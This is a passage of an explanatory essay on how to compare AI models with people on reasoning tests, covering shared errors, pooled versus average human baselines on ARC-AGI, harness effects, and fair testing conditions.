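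On the puddle problems, people and models both did well, and the content made little difference. On the longer arguments, people and every model did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. Both were especially likely to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among arguments of the same type. On both kinds of problem, the models were less confident about the questions that people took longer to answer.

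The resemblance was weaker on the selection task. Both groups did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, but people did no better overall than picking two of the four cards at random, which is right one time in six. The larger models did better than that and made different mistakes. Given the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, people tended to choose the D and the 3, the two cards the rule mentions. The models made that mistake less often than people but were more likely to choose a card such as an F, to which the rule doesn't apply.

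Lampinen and colleagues also offered the second group of people a 50p bonus for solving the selection task, which made no significant difference. Lack of effort therefore probably wasn't the main reason people failed, though 50p is a small incentive. The slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. This doesn't prove that extra time helped, because people chose how long to take, and the slower ones may have been better at such problems anyway. Prompting strong models to reason step by step could improve their answers even with arbitrary rules.

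The researchers suggest two explanations for the shared pattern. People and models may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which helps in everyday life and in predicting ordinary text. Or the models may have copied people's bad inferences from their training text. The excusing argument needs the first explanation, because if the models copied the mistakes, making the same ones doesn't show that they fail for the same reasons as people. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing what models train on to test which explanation is right, but they haven't done this experiment.

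### Comparing errors question by question

Equal scores don't mean that two test-takers find the same things difficult. If each of them gets 80 questions out of 100 right, they might both miss the same 20 or have no errors in common. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to miss about 4 questions and both to get 64 right, so they would agree on 68. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed that:

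κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they miss 8 of the same questions, they agree on 76, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Identical errors would give a kappa of 1.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) presents 2,250 questions that require searching through 800 documents, such as financial reports and legal filings. The best AI systems were as accurate as human searchers, but they succeeded on largely different questions and made up for poor planning by searching repeatedly. People did no better overall, but that doesn't excuse many of the machines' errors, because people could answer those questions.

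In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) found much closer agreement. 120 people and eight models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong. The models also tended to write more on the stories that people took longer over, even after Arthur allowed for the length of the text. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the stories and hadn't memorised the answers.

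A simpler explanation is that some of the questions were bad. With two options, 47.8 per cent is about what people would get by guessing. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The official answer is that his phone rang during a performance. The other option is that he jumped up in front of everyone, which might also have needed covering up. If a question has two reasonable answers, people and models can both get it "wrong" without sharing a weakness.

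*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the study of everyday causal reasoning, does more to rule out guessing. The researchers gave a second group of 70 people some of the questions again, without warning, and they tended to repeat their errors. In another experiment, participants were told that some coffee was on the table and that Ali turned on the stove, and 79 per cent correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with a stew, fewer than 1 per cent said that it would get colder. People who weren't paying attention would have got about half of these questions right, so something about the stew must have misled the participants.

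People may have pictured a pot on the stove, or they may have assumed that nobody would mention a stove unless it was heating the stew. That assumption is a sensible way to read a story and doesn't reflect confusion about heat. The models' answers also changed with details like this, often in the same direction as people's answers.

The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. Some attention heads (separate parts of a model's attention mechanism) responded mainly to the objects in a question, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation between them, such as "north of". Switching off the object heads made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off the relation heads made less difference than switching off heads at random. This is good evidence that the models' humanlike errors came from relying on familiar associations. Nobody can do the same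 experiment on people, so we can only infer that their errors have a similar cause.

The best models' answers also matched people's less closely. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 and 90 per cent on the main test, compared with 71 per cent for people. The model that matched people best, a small one called gemma-4-12b, scored only 61 per cent. On this evidence, "people make that mistake too" explains the errors of weaker models better than those of the strongest.

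## Which humans the machine is compared with

The 71 per cent that people scored on the causal reasoning test is an average. Researchers also compare machines with experts, with the best person they could find, or with a whole group's successes added together. Any of these can appear in a table as "human", though the numbers can be very different. Suppose ten people take a ten-question quiz and each gets one question right, a different one each time. The average and best scores are both 10 per cent, but the group's combined score is 100 per cent because someone answered each question correctly.

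That last figure is a *pooled human score*, which counts a task as done by "humans" if one or a few people in a group did it. People have a reason to quote the average when they want to excuse a machine's failure, and the pooled score when they want to dismiss the machine. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam also depended on the comparison group, but the candidates in each group had all taken the whole exam, whereas a pooled score may be one that no individual in the group could get.

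### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and now runs with colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation. They try to make puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so they need evidence of how well people do on them. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the answer for a new grid. The third version consists of small video games without instructions.

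The last column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The averages for the first and third versions come from public puzzles and games, while models' official scores come from hidden ones.

| Version | Usual figure for humans | What the figure counts | Average human result | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 98% | Puzzles that the better of two testers solved | 64% of puzzles, with three tries at each | 98.5% |
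| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 100% | Puzzles that at least two testers solved | About 53% of puzzles, or lower | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 100% | Games that at least two testers finished | 42% of plays ended in a full solve | 100% |

GPT-6.2 now scores far above all the averages. But on each test, the best models' scores were for a time between the average and the figure usually given for humans, and whether they had reached human level then depended on which of the two you chose.

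### Two testers and 1,729 crowd workers

The 98 per cent for ARC-AGI-1 is one person's score. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on its first competition, says that two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97 and 98 per cent. Between them they solved every puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) associates scores above 97 per cent with people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

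In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested a more ordinary group. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five puzzles each. Participants had three tries at each puzzle and learned after each try whether they were right. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, they succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time on average. About a third of them solved every puzzle they tried, and one in six solved none.

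Even this average depends on how it is calculated. It falls to 47.8 per cent if only first answers count. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles left before the end. The average would be 55.9 per cent if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9 per cent if they had solved them all. Chollet and colleagues say that the public evaluation puzzles have generally proved easier than the private ones, so the crowd workers would probably have done worse on the private puzzles that the two testers tried.

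In the same data, about ten people tried each evaluation puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 98.8 per cent of cases. *ARC Prize 2024* cites the study for this pooled score, rounded to 99 per cent. The two figures differ only in how they are scored. If one person in ten solves a puzzle, it counts as 10 per cent in the 64 per cent average and as 100 per cent in the pooled score.

In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 per cent on another hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues write that it surpassed "the nominal human baseline". Its score was 24 points above the average crowd worker's and 10 points below that of the better of the two testers, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could each have cited a human score that supported their view.

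### "At least two humans"

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people from a wide range of occupations. The participants worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. The figure "Humans: 100 per cent" therefore follows from how the puzzles were selected. It would have been the same if the participants had been much worse at puzzles, though the designers would have had to discard more of them.

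The foundation nevertheless listed the figure alongside the scores of AI systems. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from February 2026, on which a "Human Panel" scored 100 per cent and Land's own system, then the best, scored 72.9 per cent. A reader would naturally conclude that the system was well below human level.

But a chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper indicates that about 4.8 people solved the average puzzle in the set behind the leaderboard. Nine or ten people typically tried each puzzle, so the average success rate was about 53 per cent or lower. Land's system scored roughly 20 points higher than the typical tester. Chollet and colleagues also give averages of 66 per cent across all attempts and 75 per cent when every puzzle counts equally. These are higher probably because they include easier puzzles intended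 for training.

The leaderboard's note on the human score, "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it", is misleading in the opposite direction. No more than ten people tried any one puzzle, but the note gives the impression that 398 people may have failed to solve some of them.

The average probably understates what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted a puzzle as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds. People who wanted to earn as many $5 bonuses as possible in 90 minutes had good reason to skip hard puzzles, and every skip after five seconds lowered the average. This time pressure is an auxiliary factor, and the published averages don't separate people who couldn't solve a puzzle from people who skipped it.

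When models scored very low, it made no difference whether they were compared with the average tester, at 53 per cent, or the pool, at 100. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed results in which neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini scored above 3 per cent. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model had reached 90.4 per cent. In December, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), four teams in the foundation's competition passed 85 per cent with programs that anyone can run offline. All of these later scores are well above the average tester's but still below the pool's.

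### The arithmetic of pooling

If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of solving a puzzle, then

P(at least two solve it) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The two terms after the 1 are the chance that nobody solves the puzzle and the chance that exactly one person does. If ten people each have a 42 per cent chance of solving it, at least two succeed 96 per cent of the time. If each has only a 20 per cent chance, at least two succeed 62 per cent of the time. A puzzle that four in five people would fail is therefore more likely than not to count as one that "humans can solve".

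Under the two-person rule, adding testers raises the score even though no one gets better at puzzles. If only one person in twenty can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two testers solve it is 9 per cent with ten testers and 96 per cent with a hundred.

A pooled score also relies on somebody who already knows the answers. If ten people guess at random on a question with three options, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least two will be right. We could then report that humans can answer the question, although none of the ten would know which answer to believe. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in ARC-AGI-2, where the test-taker has to draw a whole grid. If two people independently draw the right one, that is good evidence that the puzzle makes sense and doesn't need special training.

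Chollet and colleagues wanted to establish that, and a pooled score is a sensible way to do it. But falling short of the pooled standard can't show that a machine is less intelligent than a person, because most of the testers would fall short too. There is still a case for holding machines to that standard. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If "a human" means any human, a machine has to solve every puzzle that somebody can solve to count as AGI.

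Machines also score higher when their results are pooled. In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the winning program solved 20 per cent of the private puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49 per cent were solved by at least one team's program. Comparing the winner's 20 per cent with a pooled human score of 100 per cent therefore compares one program with a group of people.

### Games that two people finished

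ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 with 135 games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few controls, and must discover the rules and even the aim of the game by trying things. Each game has several levels, which get harder. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. When a game failed, its developer revised it.

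Revising a game can make it clearer, but testing it again also gives it another chance to pass by luck. If each tester has a 20 per cent chance of finishing and the revision doesn't change that, a game that gets two rounds of ten testers has an 86 per cent chance of passing at least one round.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as "100% solvable by humans". The results in its table for the 25 public games add up to 145 full solves in 342 plays, or 42 per cent. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but giving every game equal weight raises the figure only to 45 per cent. All ten people who played r11l finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, most players didn't finish.

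The rate is probably lower on the hidden games that determine official scores, because the foundation deliberately made the public ones easier. But a full solve is a demanding standard. Four of the people who didn't finish bp35 completed eight of its nine levels, so it would be odd to say they couldn't play it.

### The efficiency score

When the test came out, the paper contrasted people, who could solve 100 per cent of the games, with leading AI systems, which scored below 1 per cent. These percentages measure different things. The human figure counts games that at least two people finished, however many actions they took. The AI figure is an efficiency score, which depends on how many actions the model needed compared with people:

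level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a player who completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67 per cent. A player can earn up to 115 per cent for completing a level very quickly, but no more than 100 per cent for a whole game.

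Squaring is meant to give very little credit to a program that tries moves blindly until something works, but it also penalises people heavily. Someone who completed every level with one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score only 44 per cent.

The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, and critics correctly objected that a typical person would score far below 100 per cent. The baseline was also stricter than it sounds. The second-best player could be a different person on each level, so there may have been no single person who matched the baseline throughout a game.

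ARC Prize stopped using the second-best player as its human baseline because, in at least one game, an unlucky choice near the start could make the lowest number of actions impossible however well someone played afterwards. It switched to the median player, which raised scores for people and AI by only about half a percentage point.

The new baseline still leaves out everyone who failed the level. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed a level by how few actions they took and picks the middle one, or whichever of the middle two took more actions. If 42 of 100 runners finish a race, the median finisher comes about 21st, ahead of 79 per cent of the people who started.

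Nearly everyone completes the early levels of most games, so the median finisher of those levels is close to the median player. On the hardest levels, the change of baseline may have made no difference. Only two people finished bp35, and the slower of them is the new baseline for its last level. That person was also the old baseline, which was the second-best player. With three finishers, the median is again the second best. According to the table, five of the 25 public games had no more than three finishers, and the last level counts most.

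### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat even this baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out the people who got stuck, so Astra's lead over the typical tester was larger still. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, but now says that AI has passed people on this measure.

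The measure counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra's score also depended heavily on its *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it can remember, see and use during a test.

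| Harness | What carries over between moves | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| Provider adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% |

The harness affects whether the comparison with people is fair. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. With the standard harness, Astra was more like a person who forgets everything after each move except what is in a notebook. The provider adapter gave it something closer to an ordinary person's memory, so the 99.9 per cent it scored that way is the better figure to compare with the human results. ARC Prize argues for the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because it thinks a future AGI should manage with it. These are reasonable grounds for using it to compare models, but they don't make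 the test conditions more like the human testers' conditions.

OpenAI had complained about this before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations was enough to triple the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chollet responded in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses built to beat the test, but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that companies report the settings and the cost.

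A specialised harness can contain a lot of its designers' own problem-solving. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game, bp35. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, but it warns against comparing those results with people's because the human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

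By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 needed the provider adapter for its score. Unlike the human 100 per cent, each of these scores comes from a single model that played the games itself. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

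### When people disagree with the answer key

ARC-AGI puzzles have definite solutions, but many tests ask about things on which people reasonably differ. The people whose judgments set the answer key are then a comparison group too, often a small one. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) took 30 questions from each of nine well-known AI benchmarks and gave them to 117 people. The questions covered subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and what characters in a story believe. On average, people's answers matched the key 69.7 per cent of the time.

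Agreement was highest, at 88 per cent, on a set of simple ethical questions. It was lowest on a test of whether a remark is supportive, where people matched the key 45 per cent of the time, less often than they would have by guessing at random. One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." It is unsupportive according to the key, but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 100 is definitely supportive.

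A model that gave the official answer every time would score 100 per cent and appear 30 points better than people. On some questions it might really be better, since a majority of people can misread a story. On others it would only have learned to match whoever wrote the answer key. It would be above human level on the benchmark without being human-like.

Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks on subjective matters, so their result isn't evidence that 30 per cent of the answers in a mathematics test are wrong. They also say that some of their advice doesn't apply to tests of abstract reasoning at the level of the best people, in which they include ARC-AGI. For subjective questions, they recommend comparing a model with the whole spread of human answers instead of one label. On some questions about irony and imaginary worlds, people confidently gave answers at both ends of the scale. If half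 of them answer 0 and half answer 100, the average of 50 doesn't represent anyone's opinion.

### Crowd workers, students and a very good annotator

A study from November 2026 shows how much one model's performance relative to people can vary when only the people change. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked whether language models could replace student research assistants. The task was to read Reddit comments containing a form of "they" and decide whether the word was plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or referred to one specific person (as in "our lawyer and their trainees"). Each of the 73 people saw 48 of the 174 comments.

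| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best individual, a local student | 95.7% |
| The best model, Kimi K3 | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of the students and the self-described English experts | 86.2% |
| Local students, on average | 80.8% |
| Crowd workers with no claim to expertise, on average | 69.0% |
| Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English, on average | 68.5% |

Kimi K3 is either 26 points better than people or one point worse, depending on the row. The students are the most relevant group for Hartmann's purpose, because a linguist would hire them rather than anonymous strangers. But there were only seven of them, and their lead over the crowd workers was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.104), so another seven students might not do as well.

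None of the rows describes the general public. Hartmann recruited only women aged 20 to 27, reasoning that young women tend to lead changes in language and would probably be best at the task. Claiming expertise made no difference to the crowd workers' scores. If Hartmann had published only the 68.5 per cent under the heading "human experts", readers would have been badly misled about what the model had beaten.

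The best individual's score is a poor baseline too. If 73 people each had an 85 per cent chance of getting any comment right, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that at least one of them got 46 or more out of 48. The top scorer in a large group has therefore probably been lucky as well as skilled. This student wasn't helped by easy questions, though, since the best result Hartmann reports for a model on the same comments was 89.9 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.1.

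A real group could pool its answers by majority vote, because its members can find out what most of them think without an answer key. They would need a key to pick out the two people who happened to be right. On this task, the majority vote did better than the average student but worse than Kimi K3.

Some of the people's "errors" were also arguable. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants marked them as generic, perhaps because the instructions also said that statements about all members of a group were generic. The models tended to follow the instructions despite the inconsistency. Accepting "generic" for the three affected comments would raise the average score of the 20 people who did best after screening from 78.5 to 79.7 per cent. Hartmann has since revised the categories.

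## What a fair comparison requires

Even with the right group of people, a comparison can be unfair if the people and the machine take the test under different conditions. In several studies of older models, changing the conditions alone changed the result.

### Practice before the test

English verbs agree with their subjects, however many words come between them. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", "holds" agrees with "man" and "are" agrees with "keys". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models of the GPT-2 generation could match each verb to its subject in such sentences. The models were almost always right when the inner subject was next to its verb, as in "the man holds". In the worst case, adding three words between them made the models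 choose the wrong verb form more often than the right one. People generally did better than the models on the longer sentences.

But the people's results came from an earlier experiment, in Italian, in which they received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the English test sentences. Andrew Lampinen therefore gave a later model, Chinchilla, a few example sentences before testing it. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that with two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version beat people on almost every type of sentence. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples.

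The two examples Lampinen gave the models contained less information than the instructions people received, so it is hard to say the models got too much help. Practice also mattered for people. According to Millière, Lampinen found that even after training, people seemed to perform near chance on their first few difficult sentences.

However, Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the change came from the examples. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence of their effect, because the models stayed the same.

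We also shouldn't conclude that Chinchilla knew more grammar than people. Most readers have to stop and work out "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked". Firestone attributes this difficulty to limited memory and attention, since people do know how the clauses fit together. A language model, by contrast, can refer back to every word. A fair comparison of grammatical knowledge should correct for the model's lack of practice and also for people's limited memory, for instance by letting them reread the sentence for as long as they like.

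### Asking in a different way

Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" isn't. As Millière and Rathkopf describe the study, in one method they showed the model both sentences and asked it to answer 1 or 2. In the other, they measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence and counted the model as right if the grammatical one was more probable. The two methods gave different results, and the second was often more accurate. Hu and Frank concluded that answering the question takes an extra skill, making explicit judgements about grammar, which a model can lack even if it is sensitive to the grammar itself.

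Nobody can read such probabilities from a person. The nearest human equivalent is probably a measurement like how long babies stare at a floating object, which doesn't require them to explain anything. The fair method depends on the claim. Someone studying what a model has learned about English should look at the probabilities, while someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can correct their homework should look at its answers.

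A dispute about analogies is harder to judge. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person on new puzzles, including some with strings of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. If the new alphabet begins D K A R M T B W, for instance, and DKA becomes DKM, then RMT should become RMW. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

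Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. People also have to count, but they find it easier, especially when they can look back at the new alphabet. A sceptic can answer that the models had learned patterns that work only for the usual alphabet, much as GPT-4 could decode only the common ciphers.

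Researchers can choose between these explanations by testing counting separately. If a model can identify the letter two places after T in the new alphabet but still gets the analogy wrong, trouble with counting doesn't explain the error. If it can't find that letter, its wrong answer is weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. Letting the model run code separates the two skills less well, because its program might solve the whole puzzle instead of just doing the counting.

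### Species-fair tests

Firestone borrows the term "species-fair" from animal research to describe comparisons that allow for each creature's limits. He describes three ways to make tests of people and machines fairer, with examples from the image-recognition networks of the 2010s.

One way to make a comparison fairer is to give the machine human limits. Researchers could make a network misclassify a picture of a cat by changing it too slightly for people to notice. But a network receives the exact value of every pixel, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. When researchers designed changes to fool networks whose input passed through a simulated retina, the altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.

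Giving people the machine's limits can also make a comparison fairer. Networks labelled some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel" with high confidence, which no person would do unprompted. But the networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose among labels from the same list, the people's choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

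The third requirement is to adapt the test to each group being compared. Psychologists do this with rewards, using water for rats, stickers for children and money for adults. In machine vision, adapting the test overturned a result about how much of a photograph people and machines need to see. Researchers had cropped and blurred photographs until people could only just recognise the object. A slight further reduction cut the proportion of people who recognised it by 0.71 on average, but the accuracy of machines by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features that the machines didn't use.

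Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that the fragments had been chosen to suit people. When they repeated the procedure with fragments chosen to suit a network, the network's drop was 0.99. So the network was also highly sensitive to small losses, but it relied on different parts of the picture.

Firestone thought one difference between people and machines had survived fair testing. Researchers had trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone compared the networks to Nim, the chimpanzee who never learned the syntax of sign language.

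Funke and colleagues trained a larger but standard network on these problems, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 images. Firestone, who knew of an earlier version of this work, called the approach inefficient. 28,000 is far more than six, but Funke and colleagues reply that an adult comes to the test after a lifetime of looking at things. Their result disproves the claim that such networks can't learn to tell same from different. It leaves open whether people or networks learn more efficiently, because counting only the examples in the experiment leaves out most of people's relevant practice.

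Funke and colleagues recommend five checks:

1. Isolate the property you want to study from the many other differences between people and machines.
2. Match the testing conditions, and report any differences that remain.
3. Don't assume that a mechanism that is enough for success is the only one that could produce it.
4. Test whether the result holds for other materials and tasks.
5. Don't assume that a machine does a task the way a person would.

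One of their experiments shows why a success needs these checks as much as a failure does. They tested people and a network on whether a picture contained a closed outline. People were right 88 per cent of the time and the network 99.95 per cent. But when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people did just as well with white lines as with black. A network restricted to small patches, which could not follow the outline round, still got close to 90 per cent on the original pictures. It could do this because a loose end on a short line appeared only in pictures with an open outline.

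### Extra demands and unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always reveals a missing ability "auxiliary oversight". They describe several kinds of auxiliary factor in language models, including extra demands like the ones Hu and Frank found.

A model may also have too little computation to work with. An experimental model called Huginn can process a question internally for more or fewer rounds before it answers. One question asked what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars. Huginn favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds, with no training in between.

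One process may interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2, can develop a general method while still holding memorised answers to particular sums. These answers interfere with the method on new sums until further training removes them. Researchers have to look inside the network to detect this, because from the outside it appears never to have learned the method.

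The opposite mistake is to assume that a machine that succeeds at a task lacks real competence because it does the task differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that can correctly sum any numbers you give it can add, even if no person uses its method. But a model that looked up its answers in an enormous table of memorised sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the table. By this standard it is fair to doubt the network that judged outlines, whether or not people use the same method, because it failed when the lines changed colour.

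One objection is that human thought is the only sensible yardstick, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from what people wrote. One reply is that human abilities are a good guide to what to look for, but the definition of reasoning shouldn't require doing it the human way. If reasoning were by definition something that brains do, no experiment could show that a computer reasons.

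The reply is right about definitions, but an unfamiliar method is a good reason to run more tests. We know roughly what errors people make when they add, such as forgetting to carry a digit, but we don't know where to look for errors in a method we haven't seen before.

### When a failure should count

If we allow for conditions, a defender could blame every failure on something other than the machine. Kahneman made a similar complaint against Cohen. Psychologists who compare animals have had this problem for decades. In 1965 M. E. Bitterman suggested that fish might do badly at a learning task because they weren't hungry enough or couldn't easily make the required response. Macphail later pointed out that there is "no finite catalogue" of such conditions, so nobody can rule them all out.

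Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe experiments in which pigeons learned to peck whichever of two shapes matched a sample. In early experiments, the pigeons usually failed when the shapes were new. One explanation was that they treated the sample and the two choices as a single pattern and memorised which side to peck. To draw their attention to the sample, a researcher made them peck it several times before the choices appeared. Pigeons that had to peck it ten or twenty times did much better with new shapes.

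Another team found that twenty pecks weren't enough if the pigeons had trained with only two shapes, which can appear in four arrangements. With three shapes there are twelve arrangements, which are harder to memorise, and the pigeons then succeeded. Under these conditions they did as well as monkeys and, like monkeys, failed a harder version.

These were good excuses because they were specific and the researchers tested them. The extra pecks also didn't tell the pigeons which shape was right. But monkeys needed only one peck and two shapes, and Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ mainly in how much an experimenter has to accommodate them. Similarly, if one language model succeeds with any reasonable wording and another needs eight examples and a special prompt, both may have the ability, but the difference matters to anyone relying on them.

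A defender who blames the conditions should therefore name the factor and predict what will happen without it. Researchers should then make the same change for people or systems known to lack the ability, to check that the change doesn't supply it. They should also make the change for the people in the comparison, because a hint that raises a model's score from 60 to 80 per cent doesn't close the gap if it raises people's from 80 to 100.

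Trying many prompts also makes a lucky pass more likely. If each prompt has a 5 per cent chance of producing a pass by luck, someone who tries 20 has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the best prompt and then testing it on new questions. If the model still fails after they have removed every factor the defender named, we should count the failure until someone has evidence for a different explanation. We may be wrong, as researchers were about pigeons, but the possibility of another excuse isn't a reason to ignore the result.

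### Scales based on people

Researchers also disagree about which people should define a scale of machine ability. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels based on percentiles of skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead define AGI by the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework divides intelligence into separate abilities and compares a system with people on each. José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors have worked on ability scales calibrated to the world's population.

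The same score can sound very different depending on who it is compared with, as with GPT-4's bar exam percentile. On a test of interpreting contracts, an average score for a lawyer might beat 99 per cent of the general population.

A world scale has the advantage that "human" means everyone. But nobody can test a representative sample of the world on contracts written in English, so much of the scale has to be an estimate. Luria's interviews show how misleading test results can be when people aren't used to the test's conventions.

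Combining abilities into one number can hide a serious weakness, whichever people define the scale. A system with full marks in nine areas out of ten and zero for remembering what happened yesterday would average 90 per cent, but few employers would hire a person with those scores. Reporting a separate score for each ability makes the weakness visible.

### The same budget

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, took unusual care to match conditions for people and machines. They wanted to compare how well each can design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, without also testing coding skill. So the 24 human experts and 20 AI models described their experiments in words, and a separate AI system wrote and ran the code without being told whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip, within an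 overall limit of 120 hours.

The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

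The human baseline was the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks, while a model's score was the average of six attempts per task. This favoured the people, so Opus 5.5 probably beat the typical expert by more than 2.3.

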